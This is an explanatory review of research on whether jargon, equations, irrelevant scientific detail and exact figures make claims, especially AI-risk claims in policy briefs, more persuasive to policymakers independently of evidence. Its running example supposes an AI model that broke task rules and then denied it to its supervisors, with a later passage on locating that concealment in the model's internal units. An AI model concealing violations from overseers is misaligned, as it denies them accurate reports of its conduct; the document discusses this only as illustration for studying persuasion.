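# Technical and Quantitative Framing in AI Policy: Does It Persuade Policymakers Whatever the Evidence?

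## What it means for framing to persuade independently of evidence

Technical and quantitative framing means presenting a claim through specialist terms, equations, exact figures or scientific detail. In AI policy, the claims are often about risk, such as the claim that a model could help someone build a weapon or could mislead the people who supervise it. Many reach policymakers (elected officials, their staff, and public officials who decide or advise on policy) in policy briefs, which are short documents that summarise evidence and recommend action. The question is whether technical framing makes a claim more believable and more influential when the evidence behind it stays the same. Psychologists, political scientists and science communication researchers have each studied part of this question, but almost nobody has tested all of it.

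Suppose that a laboratory runs a small test and that two people write up the result for a legislator. One writes:

> Researchers gave an AI model a task with rules and then asked whether it had followed them. In 13 of 40 tries, the model broke a rule and denied it. Nobody has repeated the test on another model.

The other writes:

> In a post-task compliance elicitation protocol (n = 40), the model exhibited violation-concealment behaviour with empirical frequency f = 0.325. No cross-model replication data exist.

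Both versions report that one model gave 13 false answers in 40 trials, a rate of 0.325. Anyone who knew the vocabulary could translate either version into the other without losing information. If legislators believe the technical version more, the difference comes from its wording.

### Evidence, credibility and uptake

Evidence quality is how strongly the data and methods behind a claim support it, regardless of its wording. In the example, it is equally low in both texts. Perceived credibility is how believable or well supported a reader judges the claim to be, and it can differ between the two texts. A presentation cue is any feature of how a claim is presented that can change without changing the evidence, such as jargon (specialist terms unfamiliar to readers outside a field), a symbol or a decimal place.

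Framing is harder to separate from evidence than the definitions suggest. If an author replaces "often" with "13 of 40", the text looks more exact, but the reader also learns how many trials there were, which is evidence. A fair comparison therefore needs both versions to contain the same facts. Many everyday comparisons of "technical" and "plain" writing don't meet this standard, because the plain version leaves facts out.

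A policymaker's uptake of a claim has four stages: attention (someone in the office opens the email), belief (someone thinks the claim is true), recommendation (a staff member puts it in a memo, or a legislator repeats it in a hearing) and action (the office votes, amends or funds something because of it). It matters which stage a study measured, because one can occur without another. An official may repeat a claim she doubts because it helps a bill she wants, or believe a claim and do nothing. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, sent emails about AI policy to more than 7,300 US state legislative offices and counted link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. These measure attention, and staff can click on a link without believing what they read there.

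### The experiment that would settle the question

An experimenter needs four texts, one for each combination of plain or technical presentation and weak or strong evidence. The weak evidence could be the forty trials on one model, and the strong evidence could be four thousand trials on ten models, with a comparison condition and the same result from a second laboratory. Each reader gets one text at random and rates its credibility from 0 to 10. Random assignment is essential because groups that run better tests may also write more technically, so a survey of real briefs could not separate the effect of the presentation from the effect of the evidence.

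This two-by-two design gives three quantities. The main effect of presentation is the average gain from technical wording across both levels of evidence. The main effect of evidence is the average gain from strong evidence across both styles. The interaction is the gain from technical wording when the evidence is strong, minus the gain when it is weak. The ratings below are invented to show how the patterns differ.

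| Pattern | Weak evidence, plain → technical | Strong evidence, plain → technical | Presentation effect | Evidence effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only evidence counts | 4 → 4 | 7 → 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Only presentation counts | 4 → 7 | 4 → 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both count, separately | 3 → 5 | 6 → 8 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Technical form covers for weak evidence | 3 → 6 | 7 → 7 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −3 |
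| Technical form helps only strong evidence | 3 → 3 | 5 → 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Read strictly, "technical framing persuades whatever the evidence" describes the two patterns in which presentation has an effect and its interaction with evidence is zero. In the first, readers respond only to presentation and ignore the evidence. In the second, they respond to each separately, and more to evidence than to presentation.

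The pattern in which technical form makes up for weak evidence may do more harm to policy than either of the other two, even though its average presentation effect is only 1.5 points. That average combines a harmful 3-point gain when the evidence is weak with no gain when it is strong. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, found a similar pattern, in which added jargon made circular explanations more satisfying but did nothing for complete ones. An experiment that used only circular explanations would have shown a gain from jargon but not whether it extended to complete ones.

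Interactions are also hard to measure. With equal groups, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a main effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many readers. Small studies that report "no interaction" often had too few readers to detect one.

Setting the level of evidence is a separate problem. Persuasion researchers often use a pretest, as Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders (2020) point out in *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*. They count an argument as strong if it evoked mostly favourable thoughts in an earlier group of readers, and as weak if it evoked mostly unfavourable ones. Areni and Lutz (1988) had already argued in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* that "argument quality" in the best-known studies mixed an argument's strength with its valence, roughly how desirable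 the consequences it describes are. Neither strength nor valence is the same as evidence quality. If readers like technical wording, a pretest will classify technical arguments as strong, and the factor meant to represent evidence will include the technical framing being tested. The AI experiment would have to set evidence by sample size, comparison conditions and replication instead of readers' reactions.

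### Why readers use cues at all

By the 1970s, psychologists had many results on persuasion but little agreement. Nearly every variable they studied, even the expertise of the source, raised persuasion in some experiments, lowered it in others and had no effect in the rest. Two theories from around 1980 explained much of this variation by how hard the reader was thinking.

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines elaboration as the extent to which a person thinks carefully about the information relevant to an issue. Readers with plenty of motivation and ability to do this take the "central route" and judge the arguments. Readers who lack either take the "peripheral route" and rely on peripheral cues, which are features of the situation that can change an attitude without any scrutiny of the arguments. As scrutiny falls, these cues have more influence.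 Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a tax proposal from the Secretary of the Treasury. One citizen consults tax attorneys and recalculates his own taxes under the new rules, while another supports the plan because the Secretary seems credible.

In an experiment reported in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), students relied more on arguments when a proposal might affect them and more on its source when it would not. The 145 University of Missouri students heard a recorded proposal that seniors should pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The arguments were strong or weak, and were attributed to a report by either a high-school class or the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education. Half the students heard that the change might take effect the next year, and half that it would come in ten years, after they had left.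 On a standardised attitude scale, strong arguments from either source produced scores of about 0.6 among students who might face the exam, while weak ones produced −0.38 from the Commission and −0.58 from the class. Among students who would never sit it, weak arguments from the Commission produced a higher score (0.25) than strong arguments from the class (−0.12), though the difference was not statistically reliable.

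The study comes close to the two-by-two design, with an extra factor for involvement, but it cannot show whether technical form persuades independently of evidence. Its cue was a source label. Its strong arguments contained statistics and data, while its weak ones relied on quotations, personal opinion and examples, so the results cannot distinguish students who were impressed by statistics as such from students who weighed the evidence.

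Petty and Cacioppo add that a highly motivated reader who lacks the ability to judge a message may still have to rely on cues, and they list the message's comprehensibility among the things that determine ability. Technical wording could therefore influence officials in two ways, by suggesting expertise and by making the argument too hard to check. It need not always do so, because on their account the same feature can serve as an argument, act as a cue, or change how much the reader thinks. An equation may be an argument to a statistician and a cue to a hurried aide, and it may lead a third reader to give up.

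The other theory is the heuristic-systematic model. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished systematic readers, who work through the arguments, from heuristic readers, who apply simple rules such as "statements by experts can usually be trusted". These rules save effort, but people who rely on them too much will wrongly accept or reject more conclusions. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, add a stopping rule to the theory. People prefer to use as little effort as possible, but if they are able to, they keep thinking until they are as confident as they want to be for the decision at hand.

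On this theory, cues can also affect people who are thinking hard. Chaiken and Maheswaran gave participants a description of a new answering machine that supposedly came from either *Consumer Reports* or a Kmart pamphlet. When participants believed that their opinion would count and the description was clearly good or clearly bad, they relied mostly on the arguments. When the description was ambiguous, careful readers who trusted the source had more favourable thoughts about the same sentences. Much of the evidence on AI risk is ambiguous in this way, so a cue may sway even an official who studies it carefully.

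A second experiment in Chaiken and Ledgerwood's review used a number as the cue. Darke and colleagues told students that 80% of their peers supported, or opposed, a new exam policy in a poll of either ten students or a thousand. The larger poll was more persuasive to students the policy would affect. Students it would not affect went along with the 80% whatever the poll's size, even though the size was printed next to the figure and indicated how reliable it was.

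### When it is reasonable to trust a cue

Relying on cues can be reasonable. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman cite the argument that a person who scrutinised every message would have no time left for ordinary life. Cues are also somewhat reliable. Chaiken and Ledgerwood note that people learn to trust experts because experts tend to be right. Cruz and Lombrozo argue similarly that because expert communities use jargon, its presence may help indicate whether a writer belongs to one.

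How much it says is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that 80% of sound claims reach an office in technical form and that 40% of unsound claims do. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, then gives

odds of sound, given technical form = prior odds × (0.80 / 0.40) = prior odds × 2.

An aide who thinks that half of all such claims are sound starts at odds of 1 to 1 and ends at 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. A more sceptical aide who starts at 20% ends at 33%. Plain wording is also informative, because it accompanies 20% of sound claims and 60% of unsound ones. It divides the odds by three, which takes the first aide from 50% down to 25%. A careful author who writes plainly is therefore much less likely to be believed in this office.

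Technical wording doubles the odds that a claim is sound only if the style is harder to produce for people with unsound claims, and language models make it very easy to imitate. If 60% of unsound claims arrive in technical form, the ratio drops to 1.33. At 80% it is 1, and the wording is no longer evidence that a claim is sound. A reader who still doubles the odds will then raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 67% for no reason.

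The figures also apply to an aide who knows only the style of a claim. Once she knows that the test covered forty trials on one model and that nobody has repeated it, the style should influence her much less, because she was using it only to guess at facts like these. When readers in the experiments rate the technical version higher on identical evidence, the style has influenced them, but they haven't necessarily reasoned badly. The experimenter assigned the wording at random, which removed a link between style and soundness that may hold in the readers' ordinary lives.

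### The argument in four premises

The claim that technical framing sways policymakers on AI risk, independently of the evidence, rests on four premises:

1. Technical form raises a claim's perceived credibility for lay readers when the evidence stays the same.
2. Policymakers respond to technical form as lay readers do.
3. Higher perceived credibility leads to uptake.
4. All of this holds for claims about AI risk.

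The conclusion depends on all four claims. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41%.

Many experiments test the premise about lay readers directly, using irrelevant scientific detail, jargon, equations and exact figures. But "technical form" may cover several different things, since an equation and a decimal place may have quite different effects.

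The two theories suggest reasons why policymakers might respond like lay readers and reasons why they might not. Officials have more at stake than a student who rates a paragraph for course credit, which should make them pay more attention to the arguments. But they also have little time and seldom have training in machine learning, which should make them rely more on cues. They also have positions to defend. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe how a person with a cherished view may invoke "experts know best" when an expert agrees with her and switch to "outsiders can't be trusted" when the expert does not. A legislator could likewise treat the same equation as rigour or as obfuscation, depending on whose bill it supports. Only studies of real officials can show which of these tendencies is strongest.

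The step from credibility to uptake may be less reliable than it first appears. Petty and Cacioppo hold that attitudes based on cues fade sooner, give way more easily to counterarguments and predict behaviour less well than attitudes based on arguments. Chaiken telephoned her participants about ten days after the session and found evidence that opinion change lasts longer when it is based on content rather than the source. Attitudes based on cues may therefore not survive the legislative process, which takes months and gives opponents time to respond. Yet Petty and Cacioppo also allow that constant reminders of a cue may be enough to win a vote, so the effect need not last if a lobbyist returns on the morning of a committee meeting.

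AI risk has several of the features that should make cues powerful: specialist vocabulary, thin or ambiguous evidence, and an audience with little background. But experts on opposing sides all write technically, so their cues may cancel out for an official who hears from both.

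## Irrelevant scientific detail

An author can make a claim look more scientific by adding an irrelevant sentence about brain regions, molecules or the size of an AI model. Psychologists have found that readers tend to rate an explanation more highly when it contains irrelevant scientific information. This is called the seductive allure effect, and it is evidence that technical framing persuades. Separate research on the similarly named seductive details effect has found that students tend to learn less from a text that contains interesting but irrelevant material. That effect concerns learning rather than credibility, so it is not evidence that technical framing persuades.

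### Seductive details and learning

Garner and colleagues described the seductive details effect in 1989. In an experiment, Harp and Mayer (1998) taught students how lightning forms and gave some of them extra pictures and short anecdotes about the effects of lightning strikes. Those students remembered and understood less of the lesson than the others.

Most later studies point the same way. Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* (2020) combined 58 studies of more than 7,500 students and found that those who learned with seductive details scored lower on tests. Rey's earlier review of 39 experimental effects, summarised in Australian Catholic University's guide *Seductive details*, found harm of medium size. A conference paper, *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, gives a smaller estimate, g = −0.16, from 177 effects in 50 studies. Hedges'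 g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. At −0.16, a typical student who saw the extra material would outscore about 44% of the students who did not. Comprehension suffered most, followed by recall and then the ability to apply what they had learned to new problems.

A policy brief that opens with a dramatic story about a chatbot could similarly leave an aide with a clear memory of the story and a vague one of the test result. But these researchers measure what students know about a text, not whether they believe it, so an aide could remember less of an argument and still find it more convincing.

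### Neuroscience in psychological explanations

The seductive allure effect takes its name from an article by Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008). They gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation, and asked how satisfying the explanation was on a scale from −3 to +3. A good explanation gave a cause, while a bad one restated the finding in other words. Each kind came with or without irrelevant neuroscience. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, reprint the item on the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. In paraphrase, its four explanations were:

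| | Good explanation | Circular explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Without neuroscience | People struggle to take another person's viewpoint, so they assume that others know what they know. | People make more errors about what others know than about what they know themselves. |
| With neuroscience | The same, plus a statement that brain scans link the curse to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. | The same, plus the identical statement about brain scans. |

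The statement about brain scans locates the error but adds no reason for it. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, the added neuroscience was irrelevant mainly because it restated the description in other terms.

The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to circular ones. Väth and colleagues quote average ratings from the study of 0.88 for good explanations and −0.28 for circular ones. Novices and students rated circular explanations higher when they contained neuroscience. Experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying when they contained neuroscience.

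Other laboratories have found the same effect. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran five online experiments with circular explanations and pooled the results with the original data. Adding neuroscience raised satisfaction with the explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57).

In these studies, neuroscience masked weak logic. A circular explanation can accompany a well-supported finding, and none of the experiments varied the sample sizes or methods behind the findings. They therefore didn't vary evidence quality in the sense that matters for a claim about AI risk. A legislator who asks whether a model is dangerous is asking a different question from a student who rates how satisfying an explanation is.

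### Length and content

In the 2008 materials, every explanation with neuroscience was longer than its counterpart, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) separated the effects of neuroscience and length by padding the plain versions with empty psychological wording and trimming the versions with neuroscience. Their 204 undergraduates and 177 online workers rated explanations with neuroscience 0.34 on average, compared with 0.11 for those without. Length had almost the same effect (0.34 for long explanations and 0.12 for short ones), and the two effects were independent. Good logic mattered about three times as much as either, with good explanations averaging 0.58 and circular ones −0.13.

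The result also depended on the topic. Neuroscience produced a clear gain for two of the four psychological findings, a small, unreliable gain for a third, and a slight, equally unreliable loss for the fourth. An experiment that used only one of these findings could therefore have shown a clear gain, a small gain or a slight loss.

In a second study, 255 people compared a good explanation with a circular one. They generally chose the good one, but not when only the circular one mentioned neuroscience. An office that receives two briefs on the same bill faces a similar choice. A third study, with 159 people, compared technical terms with plain references to the brain and found no difference. The effect therefore did not require jargon, although Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon can raise satisfaction on its own.

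Whether irrelevant science raises an explanation's ratings depends on the field it comes from. Weisberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) added superfluous material from different fields to psychological explanations. Neuroscience raised the ratings, but social psychology did not.

### Smaller parts and more basic sciences

One possible reason is that people like reductive explanations, which account for something through its smaller parts or a more basic science. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested this in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* with six fields, which they ranked from top to bottom as social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. Each explanation either stayed within its own field or included irrelevant information from the next one down. For physics, the extra information referred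 to smaller particles or more fundamental forces. The versions differed in length by at most four words.

The 259 participants rated reductive explanations 1.26 on average and the others 1.04. When each field was analyzed separately, the gain was statistically reliable only in psychology, though physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience showed the same tendency less clearly. In social science, explanations with added psychology averaged lower (0.90) than those without it (1.13). This exception matters for AI policy because claims about who will misuse a model and how institutions will respond are largely claims about people.

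Prestige may also have played a part. Participants generally rated the more basic sciences as more rigorous, difficult and prestigious, but they rated neuroscience above even physics. Psychology gained the most from reductive information, which in its case came from neuroscience.

Later researchers had trouble reproducing the general preference. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, did not find it in three preregistered online experiments, which used materials and procedures similar, and in some cases identical, to the originals. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a database of replications, lists another failed replication, by Boyce and colleagues (2023). That attempt is weaker evidence against the effect because its participants also did not reliably prefer good explanations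 to bad ones, a difference that readers in other studies noticed easily. The experiment may have been too small, or its participants too inattentive, to reveal a subtler preference.

A conference poster from Wilson's team is more relevant to policy. Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*, found no differences between politicised and apolitical topics, or between conservative and liberal participants. The poster's three preregistered tests are probably the same three reported in the later article, so the poster should not count as a separate failure to replicate.

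### Brain images

In 2008, McCabe and Castel reported that people rated articles about brain research as more credible when a brain image appeared beside the text. One article described an invented study in which watching television and doing arithmetic both activated the temporal lobe, and concluded that television could improve mathematical skill. Readers rated the article's reasoning more highly with a brain image than with a bar chart.

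The chart, however, gave only the total activation in the temporal lobe, while the image showed where in the lobe the activation occurred and what shape it had. The argument depended on the two activities using the brain in similar ways, so the image supported it slightly better, and readers who preferred the image may have been responding to that extra evidence.

Michael and colleagues ran ten experiments using another article from McCabe and Castel's study, which reported that brain scans could detect criminals. Their 1,971 participants read it with or without a brain image, then rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed that brain imaging could be used as a lie detector. When the results were pooled with the original data, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points, with a confidence interval from zero to 0.14, compared with 0.26 points in the original study alone.

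The public is unlikely to have simply grown sceptical of brain science, because the same team had obtained a clear effect from neuroscience text. The team suggests that the article's wording may already have swayed readers before they looked at the picture. This fits with another finding by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, that an image added nothing to explanations that already contained irrelevant neuroscience.

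### How large the effect is

Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis (2023), which Väth and colleagues cite as confirmation of the effect, combines 60 experiments from 28 publications. It covers only laypeople and includes both text and images. The average effect is g = 0.25 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31), which means a typical reader who saw neuroscience would give a higher rating than about 60% of the readers who did not. Results varied widely, with a prediction interval (the range in which a new experiment's true effect would probably fall) from −0.22 to 0.72. Without eight outlying experiments, the average falls to 0.20.

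The size of the effect depended heavily on what the researchers asked. The average effect was 0.28 for satisfaction, perceived quality and the feeling of having understood. For agreement with the material or belief in it, the average was 0.09, which would put a typical reader ahead of only 54% of the comparison group. The result for belief matters most for policy, because belief is closer than satisfaction to the stages of uptake that change a law.

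This comparison needs some caution, though, because Bennett and McLaughlin chose the groupings after looking at the data. Of the 18 experiments on agreement and belief, 11 were the brain-image experiments by McCabe and Castel and by Michael's team, so the comparison is partly between images and text. But the other seven also produced effects close to zero, between −0.08 and 0.12. The meta-analysis also averaged good and circular explanations together. If neuroscience helps only circular ones, as the 2008 study suggested, this average understates how much it would help a badly argued brief.

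Mock-jury studies come closest to an official's decision, and their results are mixed. In some, participants who learned of a defendant's brain abnormality were less likely to recommend the death penalty, while in others brain evidence did not affect verdicts. An abnormality can make a defendant seem both less to blame and more dangerous, and these inferences may cancel out. Information about a defendant's brain may also be relevant to sentencing, so unlike the curse-of-knowledge item, these studies do not isolate the effect of presentation.

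A feeling of understanding could still influence a decision indirectly. Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014) found that irrelevant neuroscience did not make an article more convincing, but it raised readers' sense of having understood it by 0.94 standard deviations, a large effect. It did not help them spot a flaw in the research the article described. Under Chaiken and Ledgerwood's stopping rule, an aide who wrongly feels that she understands a test may stop thinking about it before she asks how many trials it had.

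### Who is susceptible

Väth and colleagues ran a preregistered online version of the 2008 experiment, in English and German, using all 18 psychological findings. They had hoped for 1,000 participants but analysed data from 430, whose expertise ranged from no high school diploma to a postdoctoral or faculty position in neuroscience or a related field. Good explanations received an average rating of 0.89 and circular ones 0.20. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise.

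In their final model, a good explanation roughly doubled the odds of a higher rating at every level of expertise. Irrelevant neuroscience multiplied those odds by about 1.5 for people with a general university degree and about 1.1 for people with a natural science degree. For the most senior neuroscientists the multiplier was about 0.6, so they tended to rate an explanation lower when it included the extra sentence. These three estimates depend on the assumption that the effect of irrelevant neuroscience changes by the same amount from each level of expertise to the next.

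Many legislators and their staff have degrees in law, politics or the humanities, which would put them in the group with a general degree. A science degree might not protect an official from the effect unless it is in the relevant subject. Some studies have found the effect in scientists who judged explanations outside their own field. By analogy, a chemist on a committee's staff might recognise an irrelevant sentence about molecules but not one about neural networks.

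Unlike the 2008 study, this experiment gave no sign that neuroscience helped circular explanations more than good ones. The best-fitting model in the first 2015 study by Weisberg and colleagues also had no interaction between neuroscience and explanation quality. Hopkins and colleagues found that reductive information helped bad explanations more than good ones among online workers, but did not find this among undergraduates. The online workers' ratings rose from 0.52 to 0.99 for bad explanations and from 1.71 to 1.80 for good ones. It is still uncertain whether irrelevant detail mainly raises ratings of bad explanations or raises ratings of all kinds, and most of these samples were too small to settle the question.

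Väth and colleagues also report a classroom experiment, run over many years, in which 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge. The students rated the good explanation without neuroscience highest, the good explanation with neuroscience second, and both circular versions similarly poorly. The online participants with comparable education rated this item in much the same way. The classroom result may therefore reflect the item as much as the students, since ratings differed about as much among the 18 items as between good and bad explanations.

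An official's existing views may matter too. Scurich and Shniderman (2014) found that people rated neuroscience research more highly when they already agreed with its conclusions. But their study had no version without neuroscience, so it may show only that people favor any research they agree with.

### When a detail is evidence

All of this research depends on the added information being irrelevant, and critics have questioned whether it always was. Christian Jarrett, an editor at the British Psychological Society, raised this objection to an experiment that used popular articles about education. The brain information in the articles came from real studies, and Jarrett thought it gave further evidence for the psychological findings, so readers may have been right to find the articles that included it more credible. He argued that truly superfluous or nonsensical neuroscience would have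 made a better test.

The objection also applies to a sample item from Hopkins and colleagues. Male anole lizards bob their heads faster when they see another male, and the good explanation is that they are aggressively defending their territory. The bad explanation is only that they are looking for mates and that head-bobbing is common in the mating season. The reductive version adds a sentence to both explanations about the hormones behind aggressive behaviour. Experts had confirmed that such additions explained nothing further. But the bad explanation had contained no reference to aggression, and the added sentence gives an attentive reader the correct answer, so a higher rating for that version could reflect good reasoning.

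The curse-of-knowledge item is harder to dismiss, because knowing a location in the frontal lobe does little to explain why people misjudge one another. Even there, the words "brain scans indicate" suggest that someone has done further research. But Hopkins and colleagues told their participants that all the findings came from solid, replicable research, and ratings in psychology still rose. Those participants didn't need brain scans to assure them that the findings were real, though they might still have taken the scans as support for the explanation.

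None of these experiments used a claim about AI. Applying them to AI requires a way to tell irrelevant details from relevant ones. A detail is irrelevant to a claim if a reader who knows the rest of the evidence should be equally confident in the claim with or without it. Here is an invented example: "A model with 700 billion parameters gave usable instructions for making a toxin in 6 of 50 attempts." Parameters are the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training. If the claim is that this model can give such instructions, the 6 successes are direct evidence and the parameter count is irrelevant.

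The parameter count is relevant if the claim is that criminals could run their own copy of the model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good home computer, while one with 700 billion takes up 1,400 gigabytes and needs specialised hardware. The count could also support a forecast about larger models, but only if the author shows that larger models did better on the same test. An experimenter who wants to use parameter counts as irrelevant detail would therefore first need to decide exactly what the paragraph claims.

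The closest AI counterpart to the sentence about brain scans would describe a model's internal activity. An author might give the circular explanation that the model in the earlier example denied breaking rules because it tends to conceal its actions, then add that certain units in its middle layers become active when it conceals them. Like the mention of the frontal lobe, this detail only identifies where the activity occurs. It would become evidence about the cause if suppressing those units stopped the denials and left the model otherwise working as before.

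An official who judges an explanation by whether it feels satisfactory may not notice that its scientific detail is irrelevant. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a paper on how AI systems can explain themselves to users, describes older research by Langer and colleagues on "placebic" explanations, which have the form of an explanation but almost no content. People noticed when an explanation was missing but were sometimes satisfied with an empty one, especially when little was at stake. Langer's team proposed that people examine an explanation's content only when something gives them a reason to.

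## Technical terms, equations and charts

An author can also make relevant material look technical by replacing a plain term with a specialist one, a sentence with an equation, or two numbers with a chart. Researchers have studied jargon the most, and for years their findings seemed to conflict. Psychologists found that jargon made explanations more satisfying, while communication researchers found that it put readers off.

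### Jargon as an obstacle

Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, gave 650 American adults short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. About half read versions with ten specialist terms per paragraph. In an example reprinted in Lab Manager's *The Use of Jargon Kills People's Interest in Science, Politics*, the jargon version explains that the surgical robot works because of "AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction", while the plain version refers to programming that makes the robot's movements more precise and less shaky. Readers rated the jargon versions 4.57 out of 7 for ease of reading and the plain ones 5.27.

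Readers who found the paragraphs harder also resisted the message more, thought the technologies riskier and supported them less. Bullock and colleagues report these as indirect effects of jargon, calculated by multiplying jargon's effect on ease of reading by the association between ease and each attitude. They randomised only the wording, so that association is a correlation. Someone who already dislikes self-driving cars may find a paragraph about them tiresome in any style. The jargon version of the robot sentence also mentions AI, while the plain one doesn't, and some readers may have reacted to that.

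The same participants also reported less interest in science after reading jargon, according to *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*. Half of those who read the jargon versions could see a definition by moving the mouse over a term, but this made no difference to how hard the text felt. Hillary Shulman, who led the study, concluded that defining terms does not help. But she told Social Science Space (*Jargon May Be Even Worse for Communicating Complexity Than You Thought*, 2020) that participants had chosen not to look at the definitions. The experiment therefore shows that optional definitions do little. A definition in the same sentence as the term might do more, because readers can hardly miss it.

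*Don't dumb it down* (Shulman and Bullock, 2020) tested whether jargon does less harm when readers care about the subject. In the first weeks of the American lockdowns, 393 people read about COVID-19, flood risk or federal emergency policy, either in plain words or with many technical terms. Jargon lowered ease of reading by 0.74 points for emergency policy and 0.47 for flood risk, but had no detectable effect for COVID-19. Shulman and Bullock concluded that jargon reduces persuasion on less urgent topics.

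Their estimates also suggest a different conclusion about credibility, that technical terms can make a text both harder to read and slightly more credible. The technical version scored 0.35 points higher for credibility than the plain one when ease of reading was held constant. On emergency policy, jargon lowered credibility by 0.22 points by making the text harder to read, which leaves a net gain of about 0.13. The same calculation gives gains of about 0.19 for floods and 0.40 for COVID-19. These totals are rough, partly because the statistical model assumed that the 0.35 was the same for every topic.

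Other researchers had already found that jargon can persuade. The Jury Expert's *Looks Like Science, Must Be True* (2015) describes an experiment by Haard, Slater and Long (2004) on advertising for unproven remedies such as shark cartilage. People rated the products as more beneficial when the descriptions contained terms they could not understand, such as "angiogenesis inhibitor".

### Circular and complete explanations

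Cruz and Lombrozo noticed that researchers who found benefits from jargon had mostly added it to poor explanations and asked how satisfying the explanations were, while those who found harm had mostly replaced plain words with jargon in fairly complete explanations and asked how comprehensible they were. Cruz and Lombrozo varied these features separately in nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 participants.

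Three of the experiments, with about 730 people each, used the same three topics: crystals in wine, candy that gives off light when crushed, and a link between scented candles and bladder cancer. Each person read one plain explanation, one with jargon added and one with jargon in place of plain words. For the candles, the explanations were roughly these:

- **Circular:** Burning the candles changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to cancer. The version with added jargon specified that the change was to "base excision repair".
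- **Minimal:** Burning the candles causes a series of physical, chemical and biological changes that make bladder cells replicate out of control.
- **Complete:** Burning the candles releases dangerous chemicals. Once in the body, these attach themselves to genetic material and damage it, so that bladder cells replicate out of control.

The table shows average satisfaction with the plain text and how jargon changed the ratings, all on seven-point scales. An asterisk marks a change too small to distinguish from zero.

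| Explanation | Satisfaction, plain text | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon substituted | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10* | −0.48 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | −0.02* | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08* | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made readers more satisfied only with circular explanations. It never made a text easier to understand and usually made it harder. So both earlier groups were right about the texts and questions they had used. Shulman later co-wrote a commentary on these experiments, *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading* (Rogers and Shulman, 2025), which also separates how readers perceive an explanation from how well they understand it.

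Circular explanations with added jargon scored only about 3.5, below minimal (3.9) and complete (4.4) explanations without it. Different people rated the three kinds, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that authors can satisfy lay readers more by stating the missing steps than by adding jargon. In a further experiment, 1,014 people rated either circular or complete explanations under the same conditions. Added jargon raised satisfaction with the circular explanations by 0.80 points but had no detectable effect on satisfaction with the complete ones (−0.04).

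### Why an unfamiliar term satisfies

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that lay readers can tell when a plain explanation leaves something out, but assume that an unfamiliar term fills the gap. To test this, they asked participants how many gaps each explanation had. Participants saw fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, and this accounted statistically for a little over half of the gain in satisfaction.

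Perceived expertise can't by itself explain why jargon made incomplete explanations more satisfying. Jargon also made the author seem expert when the explanation was complete, but complete explanations became no more satisfying. Perceived expertise could still matter in a policymaker's office, where an aide who finds a technical explanation no better than a plain one may think its author worth inviting to a briefing.

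Another possibility is that readers learned something from the terms. Cruz and Lombrozo tested this with invented words. In an explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases, they rearranged the letters of "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" to make "dryholysis and egenacidosis". The 509 participants were still about 0.4 points more satisfied with circular explanations that contained such words. In another experiment, 1,012 people read explanations written as social media posts. The researchers had removed even familiar fragments such as "repair", and the invented jargon still raised satisfaction by about 0.3 points.

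These gains are smaller than the 0.80 points for real terms, perhaps because real terms convey a little information even to people who don't know them. The difference may also be partly due to the design, since participants in the social media experiment rated only one post, while those in the other experiments rated both plain and technical texts and could compare them. Officials usually see one version of a claim, so the smaller gains may be the better guide to how they respond.

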